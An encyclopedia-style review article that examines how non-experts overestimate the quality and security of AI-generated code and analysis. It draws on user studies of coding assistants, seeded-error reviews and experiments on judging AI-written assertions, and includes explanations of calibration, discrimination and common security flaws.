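# Non-expert overconfidence when reviewing AI-generated code and analysis

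## What reviewing AI work involves and how overconfidence is measured

Reviewing work generated by artificial intelligence (AI) means deciding whether the code or analysis is good enough to use. The reviewer reads the result, may run it, and then approves it, edits it or sends it back. Non-expert overconfidence occurs when a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to judge the work approves it despite its flaws and is confident in that judgment. Psychologists and software researchers have both studied the problem, but they use the word "overconfidence" for quite different results.

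Software review follows a routine. A programmer or an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) bundles changes into a pull request, which is a proposal to merge them into the shared code. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), reviewers inspect the changes, comment on particular lines, wait for revisions, and then accept or reject the proposal. Business analysis often has no such procedure. Someone asks for a sales forecast, receives a report or a notebook (a document that mixes code, charts and text), and decides, perhaps alone, whether to act on it.

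Whether a reviewer counts as a non-expert depends on the task. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company the same data-science assignment and scored their expertise on the skills it required. Of two senior software engineers with more than ten years in the role, one was classed as a novice and the other as an expert. Two product managers outscored four of the five data scientists. The scores are rough because they are self-reported, but they suggest that job title is a poor guide to expertise on a particular task. A more extreme example is a participant in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) who had programmed for 44 years but never taken a class in computer security. He submitted insecure code for signing messages after it passed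 his own tests, because he knew how to check that code runs but was a non-expert in cryptography.

Such mismatches are common. Ma and colleagues cite an analysis in which 16.8% of workplace ChatGPT use consisted of people taking on work outside their own occupation. How hard a task looks also gives these people little evidence of whether the answer is sound, because AI systems do some tasks well and others badly that seem equally hard to a human. Researchers call this uneven boundary the jagged frontier.

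### Writing with AI and reviewing what it wrote

Experiments on this subject use two designs, which summaries of the research often conflate. In some experiments, participants write with an AI's help and then rate their own result. Perry and colleagues used this design, and the management consultants in a well-known experiment on business problems also submitted answers they had prepared with AI. In other experiments, participants judge work they had no part in making. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers a series of functions, each with an AI-written assertion (a line of code that states what must be true of the function's result), and asked them only to judge whether each assertion was correct.

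Experiments on writing with AI are also relevant to review. A participant who submits a flawed AI suggestion had it on screen and failed to catch the flaw. If the participant then reports feeling confident, that is some evidence of how flawed AI output looks to the person who requested it.

Studies in which participants prompt the AI themselves have not established an error rate for reviewers. Each participant words the request differently and receives different output, so there is no common set of flawed items against which to count misses. Sound suggestions that participants reject usually go uncounted too. The submitted work also depends on how well participants phrase their requests and edit the replies, skills that a reviewer may never need. Confidence also has different sources in the two roles. Someone who wrote the request knows what they meant to ask for and has watched the work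 take shape, which may help them spot mistakes or may attach them to the result. A reviewer lacks this background. It is hard to say in advance which of them would miss more mistakes or feel more confident.

Ma and colleagues dealt with this by having the same people both produce and review work. Participants first worked on the assignment with an agent for 30 minutes. The researchers then took the AI away and gave everyone a flawed plan to improve and a flawed notebook to evaluate, both from a related analysis of the same data. Because the researchers already knew the flaws, they could count how many each person caught. Known flaws deliberately shown to reviewers are called seeded errors, and they are the standard way to measure reviewing skill separately from production skill.

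Agents have begun to narrow the gap between author and reviewer. Two designers in the same study submitted notebooks that contained every required part but later could not explain how their own model worked. People who delegate that much are authors mainly in name, so when they rate their result, they are doing something close to reviewing someone else's work.

### The basic measures

In a hypothetical example, a marketing manager reviews ten short AI-written analyses, of which five are sound and five contain a serious flaw. She approves four of the sound ones and three of the flawed ones, so she is right on six of the ten. She says she is 90% confident in each verdict.

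False acceptance means approving flawed work, and false rejection means refusing sound work. A reviewer who approves three out of five flawed items has a false acceptance rate of 60%. If she also refuses one out of five sound items, her false rejection rate is 20%. The two rates should be reported separately because overall accuracy depends on the mix of sound and flawed items. Someone who approves everything without reading it would score 90% on a batch of nine sound analyses and one flawed one, despite a false acceptance rate of 100%.

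Overreliance means following AI output when it is wrong. The manager's three false acceptances are also cases of overreliance, since an AI wrote the analyses. But when an AI gives advice about the work, overreliance can also cause a false *rejection*. For example, an automated checker might wrongly flag a sound analysis, and the manager might reject the analysis because of the flag.

Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) give the standard example of a person who reports 75% confidence over many trials and is well calibrated if 75% of those answers are correct. The manager reported 90% confidence and was right 60% of the time, so she is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

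A separate property, discrimination, means being more confident in one's right judgements than in one's wrong ones. The manager showed none, because she gave all ten verdicts the same 90% confidence. Suppose she had instead given 96% to each of her six right verdicts and 81% to each of her four wrong ones. Her average would still be 90%, 30 points too high, but her confidence would separate the right verdicts from the wrong ones perfectly. Psychologists usually call this property metacognitive sensitivity; *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) lists "discrimination" and "resolution" as forecasters' names for it. A common score for it, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

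*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes a more extreme case of the same split, in which a respondent's confidence ratings perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, yet the respondent is 99% confident in every wrong answer. The reverse is also possible. If the manager had given 60% for all ten items, her average confidence would have matched her accuracy exactly, but her ratings would not have helped anyone guess which four verdicts were wrong.

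For anyone deciding whether to rely on a reviewer, poor discrimination is a worse defect than consistent overconfidence. An employer who knows that a reviewer's confidence is consistently 30 points too high can correct for it, much as engineers correct the confidence scores of AI models. An employer can also send a reviewer's least confident verdicts to an expert, but this helps only if the reviewer is wrong more often when less confident.

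### Three findings that share the name "overconfidence"

The simplest finding is that people's confidence exceeds their accuracy. To show this, researchers need to measure both in the same unit, such as the score people think they got and the score they actually got. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues that did this. AI assistance raised people's scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated their performance by about 4.

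This result is not universal. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test and, on average, somewhat underestimated them. They did so by 0.93 of an item in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with only an AI assistant, though the differences between the study's conditions could be due to chance. Their confidence also helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUC of 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with the assistant alone, again not a reliable difference. Both experiments concern people's own performance, however, so they don't show what happens when someone reviews finished work.

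Kaufman and Murali found a different pattern, in which programmers were about equally confident in their right and wrong judgements. The programmers wrongly rejected 26% of the correct assertions and wrongly accepted 51% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 5, stayed between 3.98 and 4.14 whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they judged it correctly. The paper's title calls these programmers overconfident, but the confidence ratings establish a lack of discrimination, as defined above. That is still a problem, because programmers who accepted a faulty assertion felt about as sure as those who caught one.

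The points on a confidence scale like this have an order but no fixed value as probabilities, so subtracting accuracy from a rating does not give a valid measure of overconfidence. For example, reading 4 out of 5 as 80% and subtracting an accuracy of about 61% would give an overconfidence of 19 points, but nobody told the participants that a 4 means an 80% chance of being right. One person may use 4 to mean "fairly sure" and another to mean "nearly certain".

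The remaining finding is that people are more confident with AI than without it. Perry and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed with the statement "I think I solved this task securely", and those who had used the assistant agreed more strongly, on average, than those who had not. Both groups answered on the same scale, so the comparison is fair, but it does not show whether either group's confidence was justified. Both could have been too cautious, or both far too sure. Higher confidence is not a mistake in itself, since people with a better tool may have good reason to feel surer. It is a concern when the quality of the work does not also rise, and in this experiment the group with AI produced secure code less often on four of the five tasks.

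Agreement scales are quick to fill in and easy to compare between groups, which helps explain why researchers often use them. The drawback is that many studies with "overconfident" in the title or abstract have not measured a gap between confidence and accuracy. They have shown either equal confidence in right and wrong judgements or higher confidence with AI. To show that reviewers are overconfident by some number of points, researchers must ask them for probabilities or predicted scores.

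### From code completions to whole deliverables

The AI work that people review has also changed since this research began. Perry and colleagues tested an assistant that ran on Codex, an OpenAI model of the time that completed short pieces of code. Participants used it to write single functions, prompted it an average of 4.6 times per question, and copied the output they liked into their code. In 2026, Ma and colleagues used an agent that could turn a loosely worded product request into a complete notebook, with a trained model and accuracy figures, in under half an hour. A company had originally given job applicants several days to complete the same assignment.

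Constantin (2026) reports in *GitHub Universe* that agents now start 40% of pull requests on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and discuss code. The share was 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90%. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines in early 2025 to 61, and the load on each reviewer doubled. Automated reviewers took over much of the checking, and the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But reversals are a coarse measure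 of quality, because they don't capture problems nobody has noticed, such as an undiscovered security hole.

Newman and colleagues surveyed developers at a large multinational software company in the summer of 2026, and 71% of those who answered the question agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. Some interviewees welcomed this because AI now fixes many of the small faults, while others had too much code to read. Error rates from experiments on single functions or assertions therefore do not transfer directly to reviews of whole features, because current models make fewer elementary mistakes, but each deliverable is larger and the reviewer reads less of it closely.

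Some AI-generated code may go unread by humans. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers more than 33,000 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, although a maintainer can read a change without leaving a record. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without any comment roughly doubled.

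## Checking AI-written code for security flaws

A reviewer who runs AI-written code and sees it work has learned very little about whether it is secure. Insecure code usually runs, returns the right answers and passes ordinary tests. Functional tests check particular inputs, and a few well-chosen ones can be good evidence that a program does its job. But secure code has to handle every input safely, including those an attacker designs to cause trouble. Even a hundred successful logins, for example, do not show that a login page keeps unauthorized people out.

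### How insecure code passes its tests

One of the tasks that Perry and colleagues set illustrates the problem. They asked for a Python function that takes a file path and opens the file, but refuses any file outside a directory called "/safedir". One participant asked the assistant for a function that opens a file and received one that worked. He then added an instruction not to open files outside the directory. The assistant returned a version that gives back nothing unless the path starts with "/safedir", and he submitted it. The logic amounts to this:

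```python
def open_file(path):
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(path)
```

Suppose a reviewer tests the code with two paths. The file "/safedir/report.txt" opens, and "/home/anna/diary.txt" does not. Both results are right, and the code appears to do exactly what the requirement says. But in a file path, ".." means "go up one level". The path "/safedir/../home/anna/diary.txt" passes the check because it starts with the required characters, yet it leads the operating system back out of "/safedir" to the diary, which then opens. Symbolic links, which are files that point to another location, cause a similar failure. A link inside "/safedir" has a path that passes the check, but it can lead anywhere on the machine.

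The fix is to resolve the path to the real location it leads to, then check whether that location is inside the directory. A reviewer who knows this can spot the missing step in seconds, but one who doesn't has no reason to test a path containing "..", and there is no error message or odd-looking line to signal the problem. Perry and colleagues report that participants who solved the task securely tended either to know about resolving paths already or to come across it while searching the web. In the group with AI, 73% mishandled symbolic links in a way that the researchers traced at least partly to the assistant.

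Other tasks produced the same kind of flaw. A man who had programmed for 48 years and taken a class in computer security asked the assistant for code to encrypt messages. The code encrypted them correctly but did not return the authentication tag, a short value that lets the recipient detect tampering. Since the encryption worked without the tag, he assumed he didn't need it.

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) describes a student who submitted an AI-suggested function for turning a shopping-list item into a line of text. The function passed its basic tests, but it copied the item's name into a fixed-size block of memory without limiting the length, so a long enough name would overwrite whatever was stored next to that block. Attackers exploit such flaws to crash programs or take control of them. The maximum length was written near the top of the same file, but the student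 could pass the basic tests without using it.

Finding such flaws reliably takes experts a long time. Sandoval and colleagues rejected automated scanners because they missed too many flaws and raised too many false alarms. Instead, three of the researchers read the code together. They spent about 66 person-hours on 63 submissions, or roughly an hour of expert time for each set of up to 11 short functions. Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, also checked by hand after CodeQL, a widely used scanner, detected none of the vulnerabilities in sample solutions to their tasks. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence of security, at least for these types of flaws.

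### The experiment that started the debate

Nearly all later user studies of AI and code security cite the experiment by Perry and colleagues. Two thirds of its 47 participants were undergraduates, and the rest were graduate students and professional programmers. The experiment randomly assigned 33 of them to use the Codex-based assistant and 14 to work without it. Both groups knew that the problems concerned security, and both could search the web and run their code.

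The table below shows the share of each group whose answer contained no security mistakes. The last two columns come from a statistical model that estimates the effect of AI access after allowing for security classes, student status and years of programming. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if AI access made no difference. The effect counts as significant if the p-value is below the threshold in the last column.

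| Task | Secure with AI | Secure without AI | p-value for AI access | Corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% | 0.018 | 0.01 |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | 0.166 | 0.02 |
| Open files in one directory only (Python) | 12% | 29% | 0.562 | 0.05 |
| Add a database entry (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | 0.279 | 0.04 |
| Format a number as text (C) | 21% | 14% | 0.254 | 0.03 |

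In Perry and colleagues' study, the group with AI did worse on every task except the one in C. Several differences in specific outcomes were statistically significant (p < 0.05). Participants with AI were more likely to write insecure encryption (p = 0.017), less likely to sign messages securely (p = 0.039) and more likely to mishandle symbolic links (p = 0.019).

The best-known of these differences concerns SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary form field and the program runs them. The assistant often wrote code that made this attack possible by pasting the user's text straight into the database command. Perry and colleagues report that 36% of participants with AI wrote vulnerable code, against 7% of those without (p = 0.041). However, the 7% is inconsistent with their own breakdown of the answers, which puts three of the 14 people without AI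 (21%), rather than one (7%), in the category they define as vulnerable to SQL injection. With three people, the same kind of test gives a p-value of about 0.3, so the difference could easily be chance.

The number of comparisons is a broader difficulty, because researchers who run many tests will get some p-values below 0.05 by luck alone. Perry and colleagues therefore applied a standard correction to their model's results, setting a stricter threshold for the smallest p-values. As the table shows, the effect of AI access was not statistically significant on any of the five tasks after this correction. When they pooled the tasks, the estimated odds of a secure answer were about half as high with AI, but the p-value was 0.056, just over the conventional limit.

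The abstract's claim that participants with AI wrote "significantly less secure code" is stronger than this analysis supports. The result is still suggestive, since the effect is in the same direction in four of the five tasks and the pooled effect is large. But the comparison group has only 14 people, so one person's answer changes its rate by seven percentage points.

### What participants believed about their code

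Participants with AI were more confident that their code was secure on all five tasks, but Perry and colleagues report no significance test for the difference. Their most striking example is the encryption task, where people who wrote insecure answers gave an average confidence rating of 3.5 if they had used AI and 2.0 if they had not. However, according to their breakdown, only two people in the group without AI wrote an insecure answer to that task, so the 2.0 is probably an average of two ratings.

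More important for review, participants who wrote secure answers trusted the assistant less than those who wrote insecure ones on all five tasks. On the file-access task, the average trust rating was 1.5 for those with secure answers and 4.0 for those with insecure ones. The groups are again tiny, since four people with AI solved that task securely and only one solved the signing task securely.

The successful participants also changed more of what the assistant gave them. Perry and colleagues measured how far each submitted answer differed from the closest AI output. Of the secure answers, 87% had involved significant edits, while insecure answers ranged from straight copies to heavy rewrites. On the database task, people without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs into their code, compared with 7% for people with it. These results don't prove that distrust or editing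 makes code more secure, because people who already know what secure code looks like will both trust a flawed suggestion less and edit it more. Still, to an outside observer, a reviewer accepting this assistant's security-related code unchanged was a bad sign.

### Two studies that found no clear harm

Sandoval and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion at about the same time. They gave 58 students two weeks to write the functions of a shopping-list program in C. Half of the students had an AI assistant, also based on Codex. Their main finding was that students with the assistant produced severe security bugs at a rate "no greater than 10%" above that of the others.

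The 10% is a tolerance that the researchers chose, not an increase in the bug rate that they measured. They tested whether they could rule out a bug rate more than 10% higher with AI. They could for code that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly could not for code that also passed its tests (p = 0.06), which is the code a reviewer would be most likely to approve.

Students with AI had up to 22% fewer severe bugs per line of code than students without it, but slightly more per function, because they wrote longer code. Functions that passed their tests still averaged more than two severe flaws in both groups (2.24 with AI and 2.14 without), which is more important than the small gap between the groups.

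The researchers also traced each bug in the AI group to its origin. The students had written 60% of the lines themselves, and these lines contained 63% of the bugs, so the assistant's code had about as many bugs per line as theirs.

In a later essay, *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, Sandoval (2026) says the result might not hold for web applications, where the typical flaws involve injection and logins. He explains that C leaves memory management to the programmer and "punishes everyone", so both groups made many mistakes, which can hide a difference between them. He adds that the group with AI could do no worse than the comparison group and still write unsafe code. The results of Perry and colleagues partly fit his explanation, since their C task was the only one on which the group with AI did not do worse. But that task is poor evidence about AI-written C, because the assistant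 kept answering in other languages and no participant copied its output directly.

Asare and colleagues also used C, with 25 participants who were mostly graduate students. Each participant solved one problem with GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, and another without it. On the easier problem, writing a sign-in function, the median security score was 81.8 out of 100 in both conditions. On the harder one, processing a file of transactions, it was 54.2 with Copilot and 41.7 without. Neither problem showed a significant difference (p = 0.44 and p = 0.36), and the study was too small to detect a moderate effect in either direction, although Asare and colleagues present the second result in their abstract as a benefit of AI on harder problems.

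Participants in Asare and colleagues' study rated the security of their solutions 4 or 5 out of 5 in 58% of cases. On the easier problem, the researchers found no relation between these ratings and the actual security scores. On the harder one, participants with Copilot were more confident than those without it, and their code was also somewhat more secure, so their higher confidence was at least partly in line with their results.

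### Professionals using later assistants

Findings about students using Codex are a poor guide to how professionals perform with a later model. For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) recruited 44 professional developers through a freelancing site. Each developer completed one Java task with Copilot, running on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, and another without it. They all knew the researchers would judge whether the code was secure as well as whether it worked.

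The easier task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. Everyone produced working code, taking 14 minutes on average with Copilot and 26 without. The harder task was to let a desktop program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail inbox, with the user's permission. With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers (91%) got it working, in 23 minutes on average, compared with 10 of 22 (45%) in 62 minutes without it. That difference was significant even after the researchers accounted for experience (p = 0.007).

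Copilot doubled the number of working programs, but none of the programs that the researchers analysed was fully secure, with or without it. On the connection task, no developer made the program check that the server's certificate (its digital proof of identity) matched the server's name, so an attacker could pose as the server. Of the 22 developers in each group, 19 without Copilot and 18 with it either chose an outdated security protocol or did not specify a version. On the Gmail task, every program lacked a random value that protects users from forged requests.

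After each task, the developers rated their agreement with the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely". Most of them agreed:

| Task | Condition | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | Without Copilot | 17 of 22 | 2 | 3 |
| Encrypted connection | With Copilot | 14 of 22 | 7 | 1 |
| Gmail access | Without Copilot | 14 of 22 | 3 | 5 |
| Gmail access | With Copilot | 17 of 22 | 3 | 2 |

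Across both tasks, developers agreed that their code was secure in 31 of 44 cases, both with and without Copilot. Those using Copilot said their code was insecure in three cases, compared with eight for those without it, but Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect of the tool on these self-assessments. Agreement was higher with Copilot on only one task, where many people without it had no working program and so had an obvious reason, unrelated to security, to doubt their code.

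This study largely avoids the usual difficulty with agreement scales, which is that people interpret the options differently. If no solution was secure, anyone who agreed that theirs was secure was mistaken, however they distinguished "agree" from "strongly agree". But without secure solutions to compare, the study cannot show whether developers would have felt more confident about secure code than insecure code.

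The standard was also strict, since a single missing protection was enough for a solution to count as insecure. Some developers may have meant only that they had dealt with the main risks. Even so, approving code that lacks server identity checks gives false assurance to anyone who relies on that approval.

The developers' prompts suggest that they paid little attention to security. Only seven of the 44 mentioned it to Copilot, and five of those had copied the wording from the task description. One of the other two asked for a security review, received several recommendations and finished the task without acting on them. Developers could have used Copilot to fix some of the flaws, since it did so when the researchers later asked it to improve the code's security.

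### A web application with and without Gemini

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), published a few months before Sandoval's essay, partly tests his suggestion that AI might do more harm in web applications. The researchers hired 159 freelance developers to add user accounts and saved links to a small website. One group worked without AI, another used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third group used the paid version. The researchers gave each working solution one point for each of five common flaws it avoided.

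The average score was 1.81 out of 5 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. None of these differences was significant, though the one between paid Gemini and no AI came closest (p = 0.065 after correction for multiple comparisons). So there is no sign in this study that AI made web code less secure, and any effect was probably a small improvement.

The average conceals large differences between types of flaw:

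| Flaw | Without AI | With either version of Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 19% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 11% |
| Cross-site scripting (a visitor's text runs as code on the page) | 79% | 76% |
| Poor validation of input | 83% | 84% |
| Cross-site request forgery (another site triggers actions in a user's account) | 96% | 95% |

SQL injection, the flaw most closely associated with AI in the earlier experiment, was half as common among developers who used Gemini. Request forgery and cross-site scripting remained widespread, and few developers had them in mind. When Jost and colleagues asked about security measures, 19 participants mentioned preventing SQL injection, but only four mentioned request forgery and two cross-site scripting. A developer who has never heard of request forgery is unlikely to ask the AI about it or notice that the protection is missing.

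Participants nevertheless thought their code was fairly secure. On a scale from 1 ("not secure") to 7 ("totally secure"), the average rating was 5.23 without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini. These ratings are not on the same scale as the security scores, but even the group without AI seems to have been overconfident, since its code contained about three of the five flaws. The ratings were slightly higher with AI, as were the security scores.

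Some participants trusted the code for reasons other than a security check. One said of Gemini, "it is their paid version, so it must generate good code, right?" Another trusted the code because they did not know enough about security to tell whether it was insecure. Most participants were more careful, and many said they had compared the suggestions with their own knowledge or other sources. However, people who check code against their own knowledge can catch only the kinds of flaws they already know about.

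### When nobody asks about security

In all of the studies so far, except perhaps the one with the shopping list, participants were explicitly reminded that security mattered. Requests at work often don't include such a reminder. For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security, then watched 14 of them code with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The engineers chose from three realistic tasks, such as letting users update their profiles. The task descriptions did not mention security.

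The engineers had just discussed security in their interviews, where several described specific vulnerabilities and said they didn't fully trust AI with them. Most rated their trust in AI between 4 and 7 out of 10. Yet by the researchers' main count, none of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, and only two found a security problem that the task had not pointed out.

One of the two, who was working on the profile task, noticed that the AI's code took the user's identity from the incoming request instead of the login session, so anyone could change another person's profile by entering that person's ID. Like the "/safedir" check, the function would have worked perfectly for an honest user. After the AI had fixed the other engineer's original problem, he asked it whether any security concerns remained, and it mentioned the risk of attackers overwhelming the service with traffic.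 The remaining 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI assistants shift thinking about security from writing code to reviewing it. A programmer who types a database query has to decide how to include the user's input, which is a chance to think about attacks. Someone who asks an AI for the whole feature doesn't make that decision, so their only chance comes during review. This explanation is plausible, but the study cannot confirm it because it had no comparison group without AI, and people also neglected security before AI assistants existed. One engineer also said he would not have accepted the same code in his actual job. The study does show that participants who had expressed scepticism about AI minutes earlier did not reliably check the code for security flaws.

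### Whether newer models remove the problem

The newest model in these user studies is Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, so the studies don't measure how often people approve insecure code from the best models of late 2026. Better models could reduce the number of flaws that reach a reviewer, and Jost and colleagues' results for passwords and SQL injection suggest that this has already happened for some well-known flaws.

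More capable models do not necessarily write more secure code, however. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis by Wessling in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests, and newer and larger models did no better than others. *Broken by Default* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked models to review 89 pieces of their own code, all with mathematically proven vulnerabilities. The models recognised 70 as vulnerable.

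This is encouraging for anyone who thinks to ask, but the models still missed about a fifth of the flaws. Every item in the test was vulnerable, so the result doesn't show how often the models wrongly flag secure code. A model that called all code insecure would have scored 89 out of 89. A non-expert whose code passes such a review still has to decide how much to trust the result.

### Overestimation does not depend on AI

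The most consistent finding across these studies is that people overestimate the security of their code, even when they write it without AI. In two studies, experienced freelancers rated their own insecure code favourably. Fluent AI output therefore cannot be the only cause of this overconfidence, and removing the AI would not by itself make people reliable judges of security.

The evidence that AI makes the problem worse is much less consistent. In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, people with AI wrote less secure code but were more confident in its security. In the studies by Asare and colleagues (on the harder problem) and Jost and colleagues, confidence and measured security were both somewhat higher with AI. Mousavi and colleagues found no reliable change in either. The studies differ in programming language, task, participants and model, so nobody can tell which difference explains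 the conflicting results. The results do rule out the general claims that AI assistance lowers security by some fixed amount or always inflates confidence.

All of these participants helped write the code they judged, so none of the studies gives a false acceptance rate for people who only review code. But the "/safedir" function would pass the same two tests for a reviewer who had not helped write it, and that reviewer would need to know about ".." to try a third.

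## Checking whether AI-written code does what was asked

Someone checking whether code is correct knows what it should do, which is an advantage over someone checking its security. A manager who asked for a list of overdue invoices can check the list. But a few correct results do not show that the code handles every case, and reading the code closely takes time and skill. Some researchers therefore propose that people review a short statement of what the code must do and have a computer check the code against it.

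### Reviewing a statement instead of the code

The statement can be a test or an assertion. A test gives one input and the result it should produce. For a sorting function, the input might be 3, 1, 2 and the result 1, 2, 3. An assertion gives a condition that must hold for every input. For the same function, the condition might be that no number in the result is smaller than the one before it. The program checks the condition each time the function runs and stops with an error if it is false.

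Kaufman and Murali describe two versions of the proposal. Endres and colleagues suggested having an AI write assertions so that developers could review the intended behaviour rather than all of the code. Lahiri envisions AI helping to turn a user's wishes into tests, assertions and formal specifications (exact logical descriptions of what a program must do). Endres also co-wrote the paper on the experiment with Kaufman and Murali, so one of the idea's proponents helped test it.

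The proposal assumes that people can tell a right assertion from a wrong one. It should appeal to non-experts, because judging one line seems to require little more than knowing what you want. But if a reviewer approves a wrong assertion, the computer will enforce the wrong requirement and may reject sound code or pass broken code.

### How well programmers judged assertions

To test this assumption, Kaufman and Murali took 26 short functions from HumanEval, OpenAI's set of Python problems for measuring how well AI models write code. They paired each function with one correct and one incorrect assertion, taken from those that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written for an earlier study. An assertion counted as incorrect if it would raise an error for at least one result that was right according to the function's documentation.

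The 86 participants, two thirds of them professional developers, each judged ten assertions. They could see the function and its documentation, and were told to assume that the function was correct. This was easier than most real reviews, since the code was short and they had a working version to compare the assertion with.

Participants were about as confident when their verdicts were wrong as when they were right. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, so their approval was weak evidence that an assertion was right. More experienced programmers did no better.

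Participants who accepted an incorrect assertion also decided faster, taking 97 seconds on average, compared with 123 for those who caught the error. For correct assertions, right and wrong verdicts took about the same time (103 and 108 seconds).

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and newer models probably write fewer wrong assertions. Kaufman and Murali expect their results to apply to newer models because they studied human understanding rather than the models' abilities. That is reasonable for errors of the same kind, but the experiment cannot show whether current models' mistakes are easier or harder to spot.

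### An error that nine in ten people missed

The largest gap between the two versions of an assertion was for a function called `common`. It takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. This was the incorrect assertion:

```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

Here `l1` and `l2` are the two lists and `ret` is the function's result. The assertion keeps each value in `l1` that is also in `l2` and occurs exactly once in `ret`. It then sorts the kept values and requires `ret` to equal the sorted list. The condition `ret.count(value) == 1` counts occurrences in `ret`, so it doesn't rule out repeats in `l1`, although it looks as if it does.

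Suppose the first list is [1, 1, 2] and the second is [1, 4]. The only shared element is 1, so the correct result is [1]. The assertion keeps both 1s from the first list, because 1 is in the second list and occurs once in the result, and it drops the 2. That leaves [1, 1] instead of [1], so the assertion raises an error even though the function is right.

The assertion also passes for broken code. A function that always returned an empty list would pass for every input. No value would occur in its result, so the assertion would keep nothing and compare two empty lists.

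A reviewer who tried the incorrect assertion on the two examples in the documentation for `common` would have found nothing wrong. The assertion fails when a value shared by both lists is repeated in the first list, but the only repeated value in the examples is in the second.

Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognised it was incorrect, while 92% of those who saw the correct version approved it. Roughly 15 people judged each assertion, so the 10% is probably one or two people. The table below compares approvals for the five functions with separate figures in Kaufman and Murali.

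| Function | What it does | Approved the correct assertion | Approved the incorrect assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| `common` | Lists the elements two lists share | 92% | 90% |
| `has_close_elements` | Checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a given distance | 77% | 82% |
| `match_parens` | Checks whether two strings of brackets can be joined so that every bracket has a partner | 18% | 18% |
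| `choose_num` | Finds the largest even number in a range | 61% | 40% |
| `any_int` | Checks whether three numbers are all integers and one is the sum of the other two | 82% | 25% |

On the first three functions, participants' verdicts had almost nothing to do with whether the assertion was right. These are extreme cases, since the researchers picked the three functions with the largest gaps in accuracy between the two versions and the two with the smallest. Kaufman and Murali suggest that people may be biased towards accepting AI output, but that bias cannot explain why most participants rejected a correct assertion for `match_parens`. The way an assertion is written seems to matter as well.

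### Explanations raised confidence but not accuracy

AI tools often explain their code in plain language, which ought to help people who find assertions hard to read. Kaufman and Murali publicly recorded their prediction that explanations would help before running the experiment. They then gave participants either no explanation or one that matched the assertion exactly, left out one of its conditions, added a condition, or both left one out and added one.

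Explanations did not improve accuracy overall, and even the exact ones made no significant difference. Participants spent an average of 105 to 115 seconds on items with explanations and 94 seconds on items without them.

Incomplete explanations may have made participants less accurate and more confident. Participants were less accurate with incomplete explanations than with exact ones (p = 0.037). They gave the right verdict 54% of the time with an incomplete explanation and 63% of the time with none, a difference the researchers call anecdotal. Confidence rose from 3.99 without an explanation to 4.25 with an incomplete one (p = 0.005). The researchers compared several kinds of explanation without correcting for the number of comparisons, so the rise in confidence is better supported than the loss of accuracy.

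An incomplete explanation can be entirely true. One incomplete explanation of the correct version of the `common` assertion described the result as sorted and containing elements present in both lists, but omitted the rule against repeats. A reader would find nothing false in it, but would get no reminder to think about repeated values.

### How reviewers reached their verdicts

Kaufman and Murali also asked ten other developers to think aloud while judging one assertion for each of the five functions in the table. The developers used five strategies, often combining several:

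- Clause comparison: checking each condition in the assertion against the function or its description to see whether they match.
- Logic walk-through: following the data through the assertion to see whether it behaves as expected.
- Positive examples: finding a case that passes the assertion.
- Negative examples: finding a case that fails the assertion.
- Intuition: deciding that the assertion seems right or wrong without a systematic check.

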